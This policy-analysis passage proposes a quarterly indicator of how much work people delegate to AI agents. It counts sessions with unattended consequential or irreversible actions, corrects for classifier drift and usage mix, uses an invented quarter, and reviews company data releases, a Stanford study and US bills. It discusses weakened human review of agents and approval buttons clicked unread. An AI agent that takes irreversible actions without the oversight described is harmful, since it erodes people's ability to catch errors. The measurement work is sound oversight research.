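Companies could test whether the automation share rises before harm does with records they already keep, such as refunds, corrected invoices and reopened support requests. They could check whether departments that handed more work to AI in one quarter had more corrections per task in the next, after allowing for differences in the work. These records leave out errors that nobody notices, so companies would also need to audit a random sample of finished work. If error rates rose in the same quarter as delegation or earlier, the share would give no advance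 warning even of these harms.

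## What would a better delegation indicator record?

A better delegation indicator would count the sessions in which an AI system took a consequential action before any person reviewed it. It would also report an automation share that readers can compare across quarters. AI developers already hold much of the necessary data, but no law appears to require them to publish it.

### The design

The indicator would cover the same surfaces every quarter and give each one's weight in the total. The surfaces would be sessions in which the AI only produces text, sessions in which it can act through tools, and requests from other companies' software. These categories would be more durable than product names because companies merge products, as Anthropic did with chat and Cowork.

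To limit classifier drift, the company would keep the labelling model frozen and, whenever it did change the model, run the old and new versions on the same conversations.

To keep the mix constant, analysts would calculate the automation share for each combination of task and country, then average these shares using weights from a base quarter. The output categories in the June 2026 edition of the Index could stand in for tasks. Anthropic used more than 30 categories and found an identifiable output in 93% of conversations. With 30 categories and ten groups of countries, a million conversations would supply an average of about 3,300 per combination, enough to estimate a typical share to within two percentage points. Analysts would need to update the weights occasionally as new uses appeared, and publish one quarter's results under both the old and new weights.

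A better indicator would also report counts alongside percentages. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers have grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February 2026. If legal work had started with 100 users and engineering with 100,000, legal work would have gained about 10,700 users and engineering 400,000.

The most important addition is a count of sessions in which the agent took a consequential action unattended. For a company's own agent, records can show which tools ran and whether the user approved them, so a classifier would mainly need to judge the consequences. The company should separately report irreversible actions and actions that an automated check screened but no person saw.

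Delegation is harder to measure in API traffic, because Anthropic can't reliably link requests into sessions or see whether customers later review the output. Anthropic could count individual tool calls for now, or ask customers to attach a job number to each request.

### An invented quarter

Suppose an AI company's traffic grows from 100 million to 150 million sessions in one quarter because an advertising campaign brings in personal users and more people start using agents. The automation share within each kind of use stays the same.

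| Kind of use | Automation share, both quarters | Sessions, first quarter | Sessions, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for work | 50% | 40 million | 40 million |
| Personal chat | 35% | 40 million | 80 million |
| Agents | 80% | 10 million | 18 million |
| API jobs | 80% | 10 million | 12 million |

The company also adopts a new labelling model, which labels slightly fewer sessions as automation, and more users turn off approvals. The proportion of sessions with an unattended consequential action rises from 3% to 5% for agents and from 2% to 2.5% for API jobs. Chat sessions have none, because chat only produces text in this example.

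| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Headline automation share | 50% | 46% |
| Automation share, same labelling model | 50% | 48% |
| Automation share, same model and constant mix | 50% | 50% |
| Automated sessions, same labelling model | 50 million | 72 million |
| Sessions with an unattended consequential action | 500,000 | 1.2 million |

Half of the four-point fall in the headline share comes from the new labelling model and half from the growth of personal chat. The share doesn't change once both are corrected for, so the fall isn't evidence that people are supervising AI more closely.

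Unattended consequential sessions more than double, to 1.2 million. Growth in agent and API use alone would have raised them to 780,000, and the other 420,000 come from people reviewing less of the work in advance. Even a perfectly corrected automation share would not show this increase, so the indicator needs the separate count. Total harm could still fall if better models and automated checks cut the average harm per session by more than 58%.

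### What companies already release

Anthropic publishes monthly Index figures, and OpenAI releases numbered versions of its ChatGPT data with a data dictionary. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) allows anyone to reuse and adapt the data with attribution. OpenAI also regularly publishes measures of business use.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents, which rated tool calls for human involvement and reversibility, is the closest published equivalent to the count of unattended actions. It covers a single period, so it can't show a trend, but Anthropic plans to extend it.

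### What outside researchers could do

Anthropic has also tested a way for outside researchers to ask their own questions about how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the 2026 pilot behind the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received only group descriptions and totals. They could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, and Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules.

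*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the study most relevant to delegation. It rated the stakes of Claude.ai chats by how reversible the task was, who would see the result and how much damage a mistake could do. Consequential and high-stakes tasks made up 56% of chats with an actionable task but only about 37% of all chats, since 34% had no such task. Anthropic's summary gives the share as over half of conversations, without saying that this counts only chats with an actionable task.

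Shao and colleagues also found that the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18% of chats. The share was 59% for making presentations and 5% for personal medical guidance. Anthropic's automation share for Claude.ai was 44% in February, so two reasonable definitions of delegation can produce very different shares for similar traffic.

People were less likely to use Claude's output unchanged when the stakes were higher. But between consequential and high-stakes tasks, the share of chats in which people mainly reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, while the share in which they mainly tried to understand it rose from 11% to 21%. The researchers interpret this both as closer scrutiny and as a possible weakening of oversight. The data don't show which is right, because people could ask for an explanation to check the output carefully or instead of checking it.

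The checks on the labels were limited. For each question, the researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations and revised the wording until all ten matched. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. Anthropic found that some questions that worked on the public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and it removed one of Oxford's questions for a similar reason.

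The pilot could not have produced the count of unattended actions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Stanford's sample contained no agent sessions, and METR's came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. However, the pilot's tool can calculate some measures directly from records, such as the number of messages a person sent, and a count of unapproved tool calls could probably be added in the same way.

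The pilot was slow, running from February to August, and took a lot of staff time. Each release of a quarterly indicator should take less work, because the questions would stay the same and most of the design work would happen once.

### Does any law require usage reporting?

Existing duties in the EU and California mainly concern serious incidents and catastrophic risks, not how much people delegate. The closest US proposal is the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in April. It would let AI companies and their business customers send the Labor Department aggregate data on tasks, places, age groups and trends. The listed categories don't include delegation or tool use.

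Reporting under the bill would be voluntary, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. Companies could not submit data that their customer contracts protect, which might exclude much of the business use that the Index already misses. The data would also have to be at least 91 days old, so in a quarterly submission, an action from the first day of the quarter would reach the government about six months later.

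The department would publish the data without attributing it to particular companies. This protects trade secrets but could create a new composition effect. If a company with many agent users joined the scheme, the combined figures could jump, and readers would not know why.

Other proposals cover different information:

- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would encourage companies to share data on AI adoption and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). At a hearing on the bill, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions, which a delegation indicator would also need.
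- A bill from Senators Hawley and Warner would make reporting compulsory for certain companies, but about layoffs and hiring, as Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) describes.
- Four senators have proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
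- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports. This would cover little of the economy, but it would include companies such as Anthropic, where agents already log far more hours than employees.

### Privacy, secrecy and the view across companies

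The privacy risk from aggregate figures seems modest. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people in the pilot's data, and they could not, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each published group.

A higher minimum would also hide rare kinds of consequential action. A compromise would be to publish the total and give the detailed breakdown to an auditor in confidence. The indicator could use a new random sample each quarter to avoid following individuals over time. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis if researchers followed individuals.

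Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, because competitors could use session counts to see how fast each product is growing. A company could publish an index instead, as Johnston and colleagues did for the growth of Codex. In the invented example, the index of unattended consequential sessions would rise from 100 to 240. Readers would see the growth but could not estimate the number of harmful sessions or add up figures from several companies.

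No single company has data on the whole market. If a programmer moves from Claude Code to Codex, Anthropic's count falls and OpenAI's rises, but the risk may stay the same. Models that people run on their own computers would appear in neither count. A statistics agency could collect confidential counts under a common definition and publish the total. It could also ask employers, whichever AI they use, whether their agents can make payments or delete records without approval. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) says the proposed AI DATA Act would modernise federal labour surveys, which might then include such questions.

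### What could a reading justify?

The response should depend on which figure moved and how directly it bears on harm.

| Reading | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Only the headline share changes | Check the labels and the mix of users; take no safety measures |
| The corrected share rises | Study whether people still catch mistakes in delegated work |
| Unattended consequential sessions rise | Break the increase down by tool, industry and reversibility |
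| The increase is mostly in one kind of irreversible action | Audit a random sample, and consider requiring approval for that action in the meantime |

Suppose 300,000 of the unattended sessions in the invented quarter made payments. Auditors could pick 3,000 at random and ask the customers whether each payment was correct and whether anyone checked it later. If they found no harmful payments, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. That would be useful evidence, but it would still allow for up to 300 harmful payments among the 300,000.

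Rules that dictate how people supervise agents are harder to justify. In its February study, Anthropic argued that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommended focusing on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its argument has some merit because people approve actions without reading them.

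A numerical trigger would need much better evidence. If a regulator set a limit of one million unattended consequential sessions per quarter, the invented company would exceed it with 1.2 million. Those sessions would include 12 harmful ones if the harm rate were one in 100,000, or 1,200 if it were one in 1,000. Nobody has published a harm rate that would show which is closer, or a record of how often such a limit would raise false alarms. The company could also get below the limit by adding an approval button that most people click without reading. Before setting a limit, a regulator would need several quarters of audits to estimate the harm rate and test whether a rise in the count gives any warning.
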